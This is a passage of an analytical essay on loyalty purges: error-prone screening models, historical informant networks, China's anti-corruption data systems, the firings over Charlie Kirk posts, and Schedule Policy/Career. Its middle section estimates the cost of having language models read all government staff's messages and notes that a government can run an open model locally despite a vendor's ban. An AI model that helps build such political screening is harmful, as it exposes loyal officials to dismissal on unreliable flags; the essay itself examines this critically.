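American officials still take polygraph tests. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that investigators tested them while looking for the source of leaks to journalists. They included some of the highest-ranking officers in the country, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. A leak inquiry is easier to defend than mass screening because it concerns a particular act and a short list of people. But if one of the 50 was the leaker and the test worked as well as in the sensitive setting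 above, about eight innocent people would fail it.

### Whether errors restrain a ruler

A ruler could sensibly act on a list that is 92 percent wrong if he minds keeping a disloyal official much more than losing a loyal one.

Let c be a ruler's loss from dismissing a loyal official, m his loss from keeping a disloyal one, and q the probability that a given official is disloyal. The expected loss is (1 − q) × c from dismissing the official and q × m from keeping him. A ruler who wants the smaller expected loss therefore dismisses the official whenever q is greater than c ÷ (c + m).

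If losing a loyal official is as bad for the ruler as keeping a traitor, he gains by dismissing anyone who is more than 50 percent likely to be disloyal. If keeping a traitor is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent, so a flag with 8.3 percent precision is enough. Dismissing all 216,000 people on the list would lose him 198,000 loyal officials, but keeping the 18,000 disloyal ones would be as bad for him as losing 360,000 loyal ones.

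Without a test, this ruler dismisses nobody, because the chance that any one official is disloyal is only 1 percent. Nor does he act on a very poor test. The purge is largest when the test is only just good enough:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Precision | Officials dismissed | Loyal officials among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 5.4% | 314,000 | 297,000 |
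| 90% | 8.3% | 216,000 | 198,000 |
| 99% | 50.0% | 39,600 | 19,800 |

Errors restrain this ruler only while the test is inaccurate. If its accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, almost 300,000 loyal people lose their jobs, but further improvements would save most of those jobs.

For a more frightened ruler, m might be 100 times c. The threshold then falls just below 1 percent, and he would gain by dismissing even people about whom he knows nothing, so any useful test reduces the number of innocent victims. *Rational Dictators and the Killing of Innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) reaches a similar result with a fuller model, in which a dictator with poor information about his enemies knowingly kills and imprisons people who are not enemies. The paper compares the model with records of Stalin's three major repressions from the formerly secret Soviet archives. The comparison can show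 that the model fits Stalin's conduct, but it can hardly show that he reasoned this way. Better software might therefore have spared many people in the Soviet Union in 1937, but in a calmer country it could make a purge worthwhile to the ruler for the first time.

The formula leaves out several things that could restrain a ruler. It treats c as fixed, but loyal officials become harder to replace as more of them are dismissed. More frequent errors also weaken the incentive to be loyal, although with the 90 percent test loyalty is still safer, since a loyal official has a 10 percent chance of dismissal and a disloyal one has a 90 percent chance.

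The harm a disloyal person can do also depends on the post. A disloyal general can overthrow the government, so m is very large for him, while a disloyal primary school teacher can do little harm. A ruler who followed the formula would therefore demand much stronger evidence to dismiss the teacher than to dismiss the general. Turkey's government still dismissed tens of thousands of education staff, and it kept arresting people over ByLock after admitting thousands of false positives. Either it thought its evidence was far better than it was, or it did not much mind losing loyal teachers.

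The first mistake is easy to make with software. An official who hears that a program is "90 percent accurate" may think that 90 percent of the people on its list are guilty, when the true figure is 8.3 percent. He would then dismiss everyone on the list, even if he thought losing a loyal official was several times worse than keeping a disloyal one.

The threshold can also fall as a purge goes on. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a theoretical paper on autocracy, argues that repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later, so he comes to value loyalty more and competence less. This raises m relative to c. If m goes from 20 times c to 50 times c, the threshold drops from 4.8 to 2 percent, and the ruler would use the 80 percent test he had rejected. He would then dismiss 412,000 people, 396,000 of them loyal.

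## Informants and denunciation, and what AI can replace

Loyalty screening needs evidence, and officials who dislike a ruler rarely say so where he can hear them. Governments used to rely mainly on informants to report what their colleagues or neighbours said at home or over lunch. Software can take over much of this work when officials write on systems their employer controls, but it is much less useful for what they say aloud.

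Watching people directly takes a lot of labor. The political scientist Minxin Pei told China Leadership Monitor that Chinese local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one important target. At that rate, a government with two million employees would need ten million watchers to watch them all. An informant requires little extra labor because he is already around the people he reports on.

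### The Gestapo and the Stasi

*Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann 2017) reports that the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had only about one officer for every 10,000 residents. Ordinary Germans supplied much of its information. The historian Robert Gellately sampled Gestapo files from three regions on Germans suspected of friendly relations with Polish workers. In most of the three regions, voluntary denunciations were the largest single source of information and the Gestapo's own observation contributed nothing, according to a University of Oregon summary of his figures.

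Police could hardly have seen such friendships themselves, so these cases may exaggerate how much the Gestapo relied on denunciation overall. Eric Johnson, who studied files from Krefeld and Cologne, argued that the Gestapo hunted Communists and Jews much more actively and mostly left other Germans alone. Historians are also limited to the case files that survived the war, which Gellately (2015), in *The Gestapo*, puts at about 70,000 in Düsseldorf, 19,000 in Würzburg and 12,000 in Speyer.

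East Germany's Stasi recruited its informants and kept files on them. It had 91,015 full-time staff near the end, according to BStU, the agency that managed its records. It also had about 189,000 informants, or one for every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*. The archive lists conviction, self-importance, fear and hope of advantage among their motives. A study described in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) found political ideology was the main motive. The files may overstate ideology, because informants had reason to tell the Stasi they believed in its cause.

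### Grudges and gain

Bergemann thinks most people who denounce others do so out of self-interest, and that a government can use this in two ways. In what he calls the coercion model, it uses threats or rewards to get people to name others. In the volunteer model, it only has to listen, and people come forward to harm rivals and neighbours they dislike.

He tested the idea on 411 denunciations from Russia between 1613 and 1649, when subjects were supposed to report any insult or threat to the tsar. Free people gained nothing from the authorities by reporting, but prisoners believed it might get them out of jail.

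| | Free people (234) | Prisoners (177) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators judged the report false | 28% | 74% |
| Accused more than one person | 3% | 18% |
| Never named the accused | 7% | 32% |
| Demanded to tell the tsar in person | 6% | 46% |

Among those who admitted lying and gave a reason, 18 percent of the free people and 2 percent of the prisoners cited spite. Prisoners may have been more willing to lie in any case, and officials who sometimes used torture were poor judges of truth. But the differences are large, and they fit the idea that people inform for whatever they can get out of it. In a purge of officials the gain can be direct, because a deputy who denounces his superior may get the job.

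Volunteers also save a government money. The Soviet Union, which pressed people to inform, had about one secret police officer for every 500 residents, twenty times the German ratio. False reports are not necessarily a problem for the ruler, because people become careful when they fear that anyone might report them. The main weakness of volunteer informing is that it depends on people disliking each other. Bergemann quotes a historian who found almost no fear of the Spanish Inquisition in villages with little internal discord.

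### What it would cost to read everything

The argument that AI makes informants unnecessary has four premises: officials' speech leaves records, machines can read all of those records, reading them identifies the disloyal, and the ruler controls the machines.

The claim about reading is easy to check roughly. Suppose 2 million employees each write 3,000 words of email and chat on each of 250 working days, for a total of 1.5 trillion words a year. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take 100 million hours, or 50,000 people working full-time. At $100,000 each, those readers would cost $5 billion a year.

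A language model processes text in fragments called tokens, and 3,000 words make about 4,000 of them. If instructions and earlier messages add another 2,000, the model has to read 3 trillion tokens a year. In 2025 a small model cost roughly $0.10 per million tokens read and a strong one about $3. A 50-token verdict on each person's day adds a little to the cost.

| Reader | Cost per year |
|---|---|
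| 50,000 people | $5 billion |
| Strong model | $9.4 million |
| Small model | $0.3 million |

The word count is a guess, but even if it were ten times too low, the strong model would cost less than $100 million. Prices for work of the same quality have also fallen since 2025. A government could therefore afford to have AI read everything its staff write at work.

Checking the results costs far more than running the model. The 90 percent accurate test in the previous section flagged 216,000 people. If an investigator spent 20 hours on each, the work would occupy about 2,160 investigators for a year and cost $216 million, about 23 times the cost of running the strong model. A ruler can save this money by dismissing the flagged people without checking.

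### Speech, context and access

Much of what officials say leaves no record that their employer can read, because they say it in corridors or on encrypted apps on their own phones. Automatic transcripts of meetings are putting more of their speech on record, but people who know this can voice their opinions elsewhere. A search of a New Jersey hospital's messages would not have found what a surgeon there said in front of colleagues after Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, was killed in 2025. The surgeon said that Kirk "had it coming". A nurse reported him, and he resigned after an investigation, according to the Daily Herald.

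Even a complete record would not establish who is disloyal, because software predicts party preference much better than it predicts sabotage. A colleague can also supply context. He may know that an official who wrote "I could strangle the minister" had just had to cancel a holiday, but he may leave that out if he wants the official's job. Software has no such motive, though the person who decides whose messages to search may have one. Software can also screen a close-knit office where nobody would volunteer to inform on a colleague.

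AI screening still requires people to hand over mailboxes, passwords and personnel files, and they may refuse. In February 2025, two security officials at USAID tried to keep DOGE staff out of secure systems. The administration put them on leave, and DOGE got in. A company may forbid political screening with its model, but a government can run an openly published model on its own computers. A ruler therefore needs perhaps a few dozen administrators, whom he can replace one by one, whereas the Stasi needed 189,000 informants.

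### China's informants

In *The Sentinel State*, Pei found that technology has mostly not replaced informants in China, and he argues that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on organised human labour. Using local government yearbooks, he estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting the specialised informants whom the police recruit.

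That is close to the Stasi's share of about 1.1 percent. The two groups may do different work, but if cameras and software had replaced informants, China should need far fewer of them. China does use far fewer professional agents. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives Pei's estimate of about 100,000 in the police's domestic security branch, whereas China would have 8.4 million at the Stasi's ratio. Pei credits much of this difference to the Communist Party's ability to share the work among universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies.

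He says the technology has blind spots because it mainly watches people in public, where they can wear masks or leave their phones at home. He also admits that outsiders know little about how it works because the details are secret. Yearbooks may simply contain more information about informants than about software.

Other evidence suggests that officials use digital surveillance to decide whom to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined a police app from Xinjiang and found that the system behind it flagged people for officials to investigate in person. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compared Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance and found that security spending and arrests of activists rose. Some of the money presumably bought equipment, but the result does not suggest that the technology reduced the work police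 had to do.

Most of this evidence is about monitoring the general public. Civil servants are easier to monitor with software because they write on their employer's computers. The Turkish navy's scoring card already gave an informant's report far less weight than the use of ByLock. A government that screens its own staff could probably do without many of its informants, and would want the rest to report what people say in private.

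### The campaign over the Kirk posts

A campaign in the United States in September 2025 showed how much volunteer informants can still do. On 10 September, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, the founder of the youth movement Turning Point USA, at a university in Utah. Influencers asked their followers to find people who had celebrated or mocked his death, and Vice President JD Vance told podcast listeners to call the employers of people celebrating it.

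Within about two months, employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined more than 600 people over comments about Kirk, according to a Reuters investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025). More than 350 of them worked in education. The true total is probably higher, because many employers disclosed nothing.

Only some of the discipline over Kirk-related posts was a purge. Defense News' *More troops suspended pending investigations into Kirk-related posts* (2025) found the comment "racists should get shot" on an account that appeared to belong to a service member, and almost any army would discipline an officer for writing that. But a kindergarten assistant in South Carolina lost her job after quoting Kirk's own remark that some gun deaths were "worth it" and adding "Thoughts and prayers".

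People did most of the searching. The account Libs of TikTok named or reposted details of 37 people on the first night and at least 134 in the first week, often tagging members of Trump's cabinet. Scott Presler, another influencer, told his followers that he could not keep up with their tips, in a post that drew more than 2,700 replies in a day. Oklahoma's school superintendent asked the public to report teachers through a state system for cyberbullying and misconduct, according to Education Week (2025). *Texas AFT sued over Charlie Kirk social media investigations* (Edison, 2026) reported that the Texas state education agency received hundreds of complaints.

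The armed forces also relied on tips. Service officials said they were mostly reviewing posts that others had reported to commanders, according to ABC reporting carried by Good Morning America. The Pentagon opened nearly 300 investigations into troops, civilian staff and contractors, according to Washington Post findings summarised in Newser's *Hegseth Is Really Going After Charlie Kirk's Detractors*. By late September it had investigated 128 service members, and most of those cases were still open.

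This resembles Bergemann's volunteer model, since nobody paid or threatened the informants. But many reported strangers, so political anger probably mattered more than it did among the Russian villagers he studied.

Software could have found the public posts faster, sorted Presler's tips and matched accounts to lists of government staff. It could also have spread mistakes faster. Even without it, the campaign blamed at least five people for comments that others had made. Software could not easily have found posts that only friends could see, such as those of Maria Ruhtenberg, a public defender in Iowa. A Facebook friend she barely knew complained to her employer, which fired her less than five days after her first post, according to GBH's *People fired over Charlie Kirk posts get big payouts* (2026).

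It took Ruhtenberg nine weeks to get her job back, and she later received $125,000. Others also did well against public employers, although some did not return to work:

| Employee | Settlement | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, Tennessee | $500,000 | Reinstated |
| State biologist, Florida | $485,000 | Left |
| University health educator, Indiana | $225,000 | Left |
| Teacher, Iowa | $145,000 | Resigned |

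Later settlements in Georgia and Tennessee ranged from nearly $300,000 to $1.9 million (Jarrett, 2026, *Schools, Counties Losing Thousands After Firings Over Kirk Comments*). In August 2026 an administrative judge in Florida recommended that a suspended teacher return to work with back pay (Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Florida court says teacher who made Kirk comments should be reinstated*). A Coast Guard contractor's suit against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth survived a procedural challenge in September, but the ruling did not decide whether the firing was lawful.

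Few of those punished seem to have gone to court. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, knew of only 14 federal suits by fired workers in May 2026, according to Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements* (2026). That count excludes state courts and private employers. The informants risked little. The Florida biologist, Brittney Brown, still does not know who took the screenshot that got her fired.

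Some employees lost their suits. A federal judge dismissed an administrator's suit against the University of Mississippi because the disruption her post had caused outweighed her right to share it, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Her lawyer said she would appeal. Brown's agency also argued that Brown's post had caused disruption, and an official told the court that the agency had received "hundreds of citizen contacts". The agency could produce only dozens of complaints, and the court sanctioned it. Where disruption counts against an employee, the number of complaints matters, and a few people with a language model could now write several hundred differently worded complaints in an afternoon.

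## China's discipline inspectors and their data systems

The Chinese Communist Party can often remove an official it distrusts without proving disloyalty, because many officials have broken some financial rule. Its inspectors increasingly find these violations by comparing government databases. This works much better than scanning messages for disloyalty, because a double payment is easier to verify than an opinion. But the inspectors cannot pursue everyone who is guilty, so a leader who chooses their targets can use them to purge his rivals.

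### From a tip to a prison sentence

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) polices the party's members. In 2018 China added the National Supervisory Commission, which shares the CCDI's offices and staff and also covers public employees outside the party. Provinces, cities and counties have similar pairs of bodies.

A case usually starts with a complaint, an audit or a mismatch between databases. Inspectors make a preliminary inquiry, for example into the official's bank accounts, and open a formal case if they find enough evidence. In serious cases they can detain him without access to a lawyer. Until 2018 they did this under party rules, in a practice called *shuanggui*. Its legal replacement, *liuzhi*, could originally last up to six months, but since June 2025 inspectors have been able to hold some suspects longer. Party punishments range from a warning to expulsion,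 and a public employee can also lose his rank or his job. If the inspectors suspect a crime, they pass the case to prosecutors.

Officials are rarely cleared once an investigation is announced. Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, studied the campaign that Xi Jinping launched after becoming party leader in November 2012. They could not find any announced investigation that ended in dropped charges or exoneration.

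Inspectors opened 1.012 million cases in 2025 and punished 983,000 people, both records, according to Chinascope's *China Reports Record 1 Million Corruption Cases in 2025*. In the first nine months of 2026 they opened 800,000 cases and punished 680,000 people. Dong and Sun's *Discipline Inspectors Punished 680,000 People in the First Three Quarters* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, breaks these figures down by rank:

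| Rank | Cases opened | People punished |
|---|---|---|
| Province or ministry level and above | 73 | 105 |
| Department or bureau level | 4,203 | 3,680 |
| County or division level | 34,000 | 28,000 |
| Township or section level | 114,000 | 92,000 |
| Ordinary officials | not given | 89,000 |
| People in villages, companies and elsewhere | not given | 467,000 |

More people were punished than investigated at the top because some of their cases dated from earlier years.

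Most of this discipline does not amount to a purge. More than two-thirds of the people punished held no official rank, and many kept their jobs. Inspectors also count milder interventions, such as warning talks. Of the 1.385 million interventions in those nine months, only about 9 percent fell into the two most serious categories, which cover heavy punishments and suspected crimes. Prosecutors charged just over 26,000 people in such cases in the first eleven months of 2025, according to China Daily's *China maintains high-pressure anti-graft drive, sees rising prosecutions in 2025* (2026). That is roughly 3 percent of the number punished.

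### Choosing among the guilty

Suppose a province has 1,000 senior officials, 600 of whom have taken bribes, and its inspectors can handle 60 cases a year. A new party secretary takes over from a rival who promoted 200 of the officials, including 120 of the bribe-takers. If the inspectors drew names at random from the guilty, they would investigate about 12 of the rival's people. If the secretary chose the names, all 60 could be guilty officials whom the rival promoted. The list would have a precision of 100 percent and still serve as a purge, and a judge who saw only one of the cases would find nothing wrong with it.

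In *Weapons of the Powerful*, Zhu and Zhang (2016) explain why Chinese leaders have so much choice over whom to charge with corruption. Corruption can mean taking as little as 5,000 yuan, and the term also covers dishonesty and adultery. Offences typically come to light five to eight years after they begin, so most provinces probably have many undiscovered ones. Local party committees largely control the inspectors' pay and promotion. Leaders can also gain by leaving officials alone, because officials have reason to be grateful if they know their superior could have them charged.

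To test whether rivalry drives investigations, Zhu and Zhang counted the officials of county rank and above whom prosecutors investigated in each of 31 provinces from 1996 to 2012. They assigned a provincial party secretary to a strong faction if he shared a birthplace, school or workplace with a current or former member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group. They treated each child of a senior revolutionary as a separate faction.

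When a secretary from one strong faction replaced a secretary from another, investigations rose by 13 to 17 a year, or 15 to 20 percent. Most of the increase came from the third year onwards. The increase nearly disappeared if the new secretary had worked in the province for a long time and so already had allies there. When both secretaries belonged to the same faction, investigations seem to have fallen.

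The study found no clear increase when an outsider's predecessor had no powerful patron. This counts against the explanation that outsiders simply find it easier to investigate honestly because none of the culprits are their friends, which should hold whether or not the predecessor had a patron. The study's main weaknesses are that a shared birthplace is a rough guide to an alliance and that the data stop just as Xi's campaign begins.

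Lorentzen and Lu cover that campaign's first wave, up to September 2015, and their results partly support the party's account. Using a 2012 World Bank survey of 2,700 firms in 23 cities, they found that inspectors later caught more officials in cities where firms had complained more about corruption, courts and permits. They also estimate that city leaders promoted despite weak economic growth and without the usual career background were about 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to face charges than other promoted leaders. Bo Xilai, widely seen as Xi's most serious rival, had relatively few associates among the accused, which would be surprising if the main aim was to destroy Xi's competitors.

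But the study also found that none of Xi's associates among 322 provincial leaders in office in 2012 faced charges. The 27 leaders who were charged shared no home province, school or workplace with him. If such ties made no difference, there would be about a 3 percent chance of a result like this. Ties to the other six members of the Standing Committee gave no apparent protection.

The finding about promotions is of limited help in deciding between the two explanations, because a patron builds a faction partly by promoting mediocre people who depend on him. Charging those people might restore promotion on merit, break up a rival's network, or do both. *Decline of Factions* offers a third view, calling the campaign a "broad purge" in which officials below the top cannot reliably tell what would keep them safe.

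There is other evidence that the campaign reduced corruption. Officials became wary of showing off luxury goods, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Twelve Years Later, Did China's Sweeping Anticorruption Campaign Deliver?* (2024). Research cited by Lorentzen and Lu found that politically connected firms had been buying land at steep discounts, a practice that declined sharply as the campaign spread. Most of the people punished were probably guilty of something, but closeness to Xi probably protected others who were no less corrupt. The motives for punishing top officials are openly mixed. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, notes that several former ministers were accused of political disloyalty as well as corruption.

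### Comparing the records

Most of the inspectors' data tools simply compare records from different sources. Ma Jiangbo's *Using AI to Catch Corrupt Officials* (2026), a commentary that draws on the CCDI's newspaper and website, describes an official in a village near Ningbo who drew a government subsidy for his post while claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefit. Each department's records looked correct on their own, and the fraud became visible only when a program compared them. Other programs compare officials' property, their relatives' companies and the winners of public contracts.

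An early system called Zero Trust went further into officials' private lives, as Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in February 2019 (*Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*). The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the party's inspectors, who trained it by marking suspicious entries in old data by hand. It could search more than 150 government databases and map an official's family and friends. When the official's savings suddenly rose or a relative bid for a government contract, it calculated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if that probability passed a set level.

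Zero Trust had reportedly caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in the 30 counties and cities that tried it. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. According to the article, more than 1.4 million people were disciplined nationwide in that period, so the system accounted for about 0.6 percent of them while covering roughly 1 percent of the country's area. That isn't obviously a high yield, although these were poor, remote places. The number of innocent people the system flagged is unknown.

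Several places, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, had switched the system off by 2019. Researchers suspected that local officials disliked being watched, which is plausible, but the system was their own and they had a motive to blame its users. The system also lacked clear legal authority to search sensitive databases, and it gave poor explanations of why it had flagged someone.

Newer systems are much larger. The one in Zhejiang province links 153 government systems and runs more than 2,900 models, many built from rules that inspectors derived from about 1,000 past cases. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red alerts, and inspectors had confirmed 73 percent of them, or about 145,000. The hypothetical loyalty test described earlier was right about only 8.3 percent of the people it flagged. This comparison somewhat overstates the Zhejiang system's accuracy, because inspectors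 were evaluating their own system and only 59,000 alerts became leads for further investigation.

In Wuhan, inspectors compared repair records, staff lists and computer logs for the funds that pay for housing estate repairs. They found that a company with only a few employees and no building crew had won work worth 66.1 million yuan on 116 estates. Within a month they opened cases against nine public employees.

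In Jiangshan, a city in Zhejiang, a program rescanned old records of a public lighting project and flagged the winning bidder's unusually high score, although all the paperwork was in order. Inspectors followed the lead to Feng Jiang, an official who had taken bribes from bidders to pay off members of the committees that judged the tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in November 2025.

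### Language models and political scores

Language models seem to do little of this work so far. RSIS reports that inspectors in the city of Suihua used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to find three dead people still receiving old-age subsidies. An ordinary comparison of payments with death records would have found them too. RSIS also says that DeepSeek traced a bribery network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours instead of three months, but gives no source or location. Ma reports that language models mostly help inspectors with guidance and paperwork, and that in June 2026 the CCDI spoke of developing its own models "cautiously".

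Some proposals come closer to monitoring opinion. Legal Daily's *AI Helps Target Integrity Education* (2026), an opinion piece, recommends using AI to profile officials, mainly to tailor warnings about corruption to each one. It also praises a chat program that lets party members confide their worries anonymously and can deal with early signs of trouble in their thinking. Officials would be unlikely to express disloyal views to the program unless they strongly trusted its anonymity.

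Chongqing already scores its party committees on political criteria. *Technology Empowers Political Supervision* (China Discipline Inspection and Supervision News, 2026) describes a system that collects data from 27 public bodies and rates the "political ecology" of 255 committees, including their political leadership and ideological guidance. The system has issued 323 warnings. The article's one example is a state-owned company with weak party organisation and a risk of losing public assets, so the score covers ordinary management as well as politics. The system rates organisations, but a poor score could easily count against the person in charge.

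The best-known Chinese claim to measure loyalty came from a science centre in Hefei, which posted a video about a new device on 30 June 2022 and soon deleted it. The device used facial expressions, brain waves and the skin's electrical conductivity to judge how well party members concentrated on and absorbed political education. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* quotes the accompanying text, in which the centre claimed the device could also measure how far people "feel grateful" to the party and follow its lead. The researchers had monitored 43 party members from their own team, according to a Times report summarised in Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*.

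The post gave no accuracy figures. At most, the device might have measured attention, and a secret opponent may listen to a political lecture more closely than a bored loyalist. There is no sign that the party used it to select or dismiss anyone.

### Whether data limits the choice of targets

Whether these tools restrain a leader depends largely on whether inspectors start with the records or with a particular person. If a program compares everyone's records and inspectors must follow up every serious mismatch, a leader will struggle to protect a corrupt friend. Xiong, in *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, defends Zhejiang's system on similar grounds, saying it constrains people in power instead of controlling ordinary citizens. But the local governments that switched off Zero Trust show that this restraint is weak when the people under scrutiny control the system.

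If inspectors start from a name, the same databases widen the range of officials a leader can target. An inspector with access to 150 of them might find an undeclared flat or a cousin's contract for almost any official his superior wants removed, which used to take a tip or weeks of digging. Personnel files are also becoming easier to search. Gansu province has put the CVs of officials from deputy county level upwards into a structured database, according to China Newsweek's *1,200 Cadre Files, More than 200 Problems* (2026). Its stated purpose is choosing and managing officials, but a leader could also use it to look for a rival's followers by searching for shared schools and workplaces, which Zhu and Zhang used to identify factions.

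Unused alerts may also give leaders leverage over officials. At least 85,000 of Zhejiang's confirmed alerts did not become leads. Most were presumably trivial, but if the records are kept, a superior could later use them against an official who displeases him.

The effect may well differ by level of government. If a county's alerts also go to the province and to Beijing, the county's party secretary has less freedom to shield his friends, while the leaders above him have a longer list of people they could remove. Zhu and Zhang's method could test whether automated alerts restrain local leaders. If they do, investigations in provinces that rely heavily on the alerts should rise less after a rival takes over. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

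## Schedule Policy/Career and political criteria in hiring

A Chinese leader who wants an official gone can usually find an offence to charge him with, but an American agency must normally be ready to prove its case for a firing to an outside board. The Trump administration has spent nearly two years trying to remove that requirement. It has made about 8,000 career officials at-will employees, claimed that the Constitution lets the president fire many others, and asked job applicants how they would advance his policies. One federal worker has said that AI is helping to choose which posts lose protection. There is no confirmed case of the government using AI to rank officials or applicants by loyalty.

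### The protection and its exception

Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an agency can remove a career employee who has finished probation only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service". It normally has to give 30 days' written notice of its reasons and let the employee reply. If the agency then removes him, he can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), a three-member body that judges such cases, and then to a federal appeals court. The Office of Special Counsel, also outside the agency, investigates complaints that an agency punished someone for his politics or for reporting wrongdoing.

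Neither protection covers posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). Congress did not define the phrase, and earlier administrations applied it mostly to political appointees, who leave with the president who chose them. In 2024 OPM, the government's personnel agency, wrote that interpretation into its regulations.

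OPM dropped the reading in 2026, pointing out that Congress had kept the exception when it gave more staff a right of appeal in 1990. It also cited a 1963 case in which an appeals court let an agency remove a man from a policy post because his superiors did not think he would advance their policies. The case gives some support to treating such jobs differently, but it predates the current law by fifteen years. Much of the legal dispute over Schedule Policy/Career is about whether the exception covers career officials who, for example, draft regulations.

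### From Schedule F to the order of June 2026

Trump first tried to apply the exception to career staff in October 2020, with an order creating Schedule F. He lost the election two weeks later and never carried out the order, and President Biden revoked it (Defense One, 2026). In 2024, OPM issued regulations meant to make a revival harder, partly by guaranteeing an appeal to anyone an agency moved into such a category involuntarily.

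Trump revived the plan on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and it became Schedule Policy/Career. A week later, OPM told agency heads to ignore one of the 2024 regulations. A lawyer objected in Axios' *Which federal workers could lose protections under Trump order* (2025) that the law does not work that way. Government Executive (2026) reported that OPM eventually took the slower route of proposing new regulations for public comment. OPM received 40,500 comments, 94 percent of them opposed, and issued the final rule in February 2026.

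The 2024 regulations probably helped to delay Trump but did not stop him. Nobody lost protection until 3 June 2026, more than sixteen months after his first order. By then more than 420,000 employees had left the government in other ways, according to OPM data cited by E&E News.

The June order lists the positions in a 229-page appendix. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, by the law professor Nick Bednar (2026), counts over 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. About 8,000 people held them, far fewer than the 50,000 the administration had said it might move. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said 97 percent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

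The order affected agencies unevenly. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, had 137 positions on the list and a workforce of 518. The Department of Agriculture had 81 positions on the list and more than 74,000 staff. Many of the listed jobs concern purchasing, personnel or budgets. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also moved epidemiologists and physicians into Schedule Policy/Career.

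When Trump returned to office, the government had about 4,000 political appointees among 2.3 million civilian employees, according to Michigan Public (2025). The June order therefore roughly tripled the number of officials a president could dismiss at will, and the full 50,000 would have multiplied it by more than thirteen.

Bednar suspects the first list is short for tactical reasons. Courts are more likely to accept that senior supervisors make policy, and a favourable ruling on them would make a longer list easier to defend. An OPM spokesperson said only that the administration had chosen to focus on the most senior career policy officials, according to Government Executive's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*.

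### How conversion works

Agencies propose posts to move into Schedule Policy/Career, OPM sends its recommendations to the president, and the president decides. Under the 2020 plan, OPM would have made the transfers itself, E&E News notes. The change may help the administration in court. Judges can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or badly explained, but the law that lets them do so does not count the president as an agency.

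Employees cannot appeal the transfer, according to FEDmanager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*. Those on the June list became at-will employees on the day Trump signed the order, and agencies then had seven days to tell them.

| | Ordinary career post | Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | On merit | On merit |
| Grounds for removal | A cause the agency can prove | Performance, conduct or "mission-based" reasons |
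| Procedure | Notice, a chance to reply, then a decision | A single letter, usually with some notice |
| Appeal to the MSPB | Yes | No |
| Complaints of political firing or reprisal against a whistleblower | Office of Special Counsel | The employing agency |

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued guidance asking agencies to contact it before firing anyone and to judge each person individually. Its examples of mission-based reasons for firing someone include losing a security clearance and refusing a transfer elsewhere in the country. An agency could therefore order an unwelcome official to move from Washington to Alaska and dismiss him if he refuses. An agency that decides a post should not be on the list must petition OPM's director, who forwards the request to the president.

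This procedure does not require an agency to reveal how it picked the person. If the agency had used a program that scores staff on their messages, the letter would not have to mention the score, and the official would have no appeal to the board in which to ask about it.

### Accountability and enforcement

The administration argues that voters lose their say when officials resist the president, partly because officials are slow to remove. Removing one and defending the decision on appeal often takes a year or more, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, so an obstructive official may outlast the president. The White House also cites a poll in which a plurality of senior federal employees in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from Trump if they thought it bad policy. If the poll was sound, its result should worry anyone who believes officials must follow lawful orders,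 though poll answers are weak evidence of what people do at work.

The White House promised that agencies would disregard political affiliation when removing people, and Kupor told reporters that there were "zero loyalty tests in this". Staff do not have to personally support the president or his policies, but they must "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability" and can be dismissed for failing to do so.

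It makes sense to treat an official's sabotage of a lawful policy as her employer's concern and her vote as private. Critics mainly object that nobody outside the agency enforces this distinction.

Suppose a manager fires an economist because she gave money to a Democrat, but the letter cites "unacceptable performance," one of the reasons suggested in OPM's sample notice. Under the old procedure, the agency would have had to show the MSPB that her work was bad, and the Special Counsel could have investigated the manager's motive. Now she would have to complain to the agency that fired her. She might still have a constitutional claim, but she would have to find evidence of the motive herself.

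Several American states already employ many of their staff at will. Government Executive reports that, according to good-government groups, this has had mixed effects on productivity and reports of political and personal favouritism have increased.

Congress could leave these posts at-will but let the Special Counsel investigate claims of political firing. The accountability argument for at-will status does not depend on having agencies judge complaints against themselves.

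### The search for more posts

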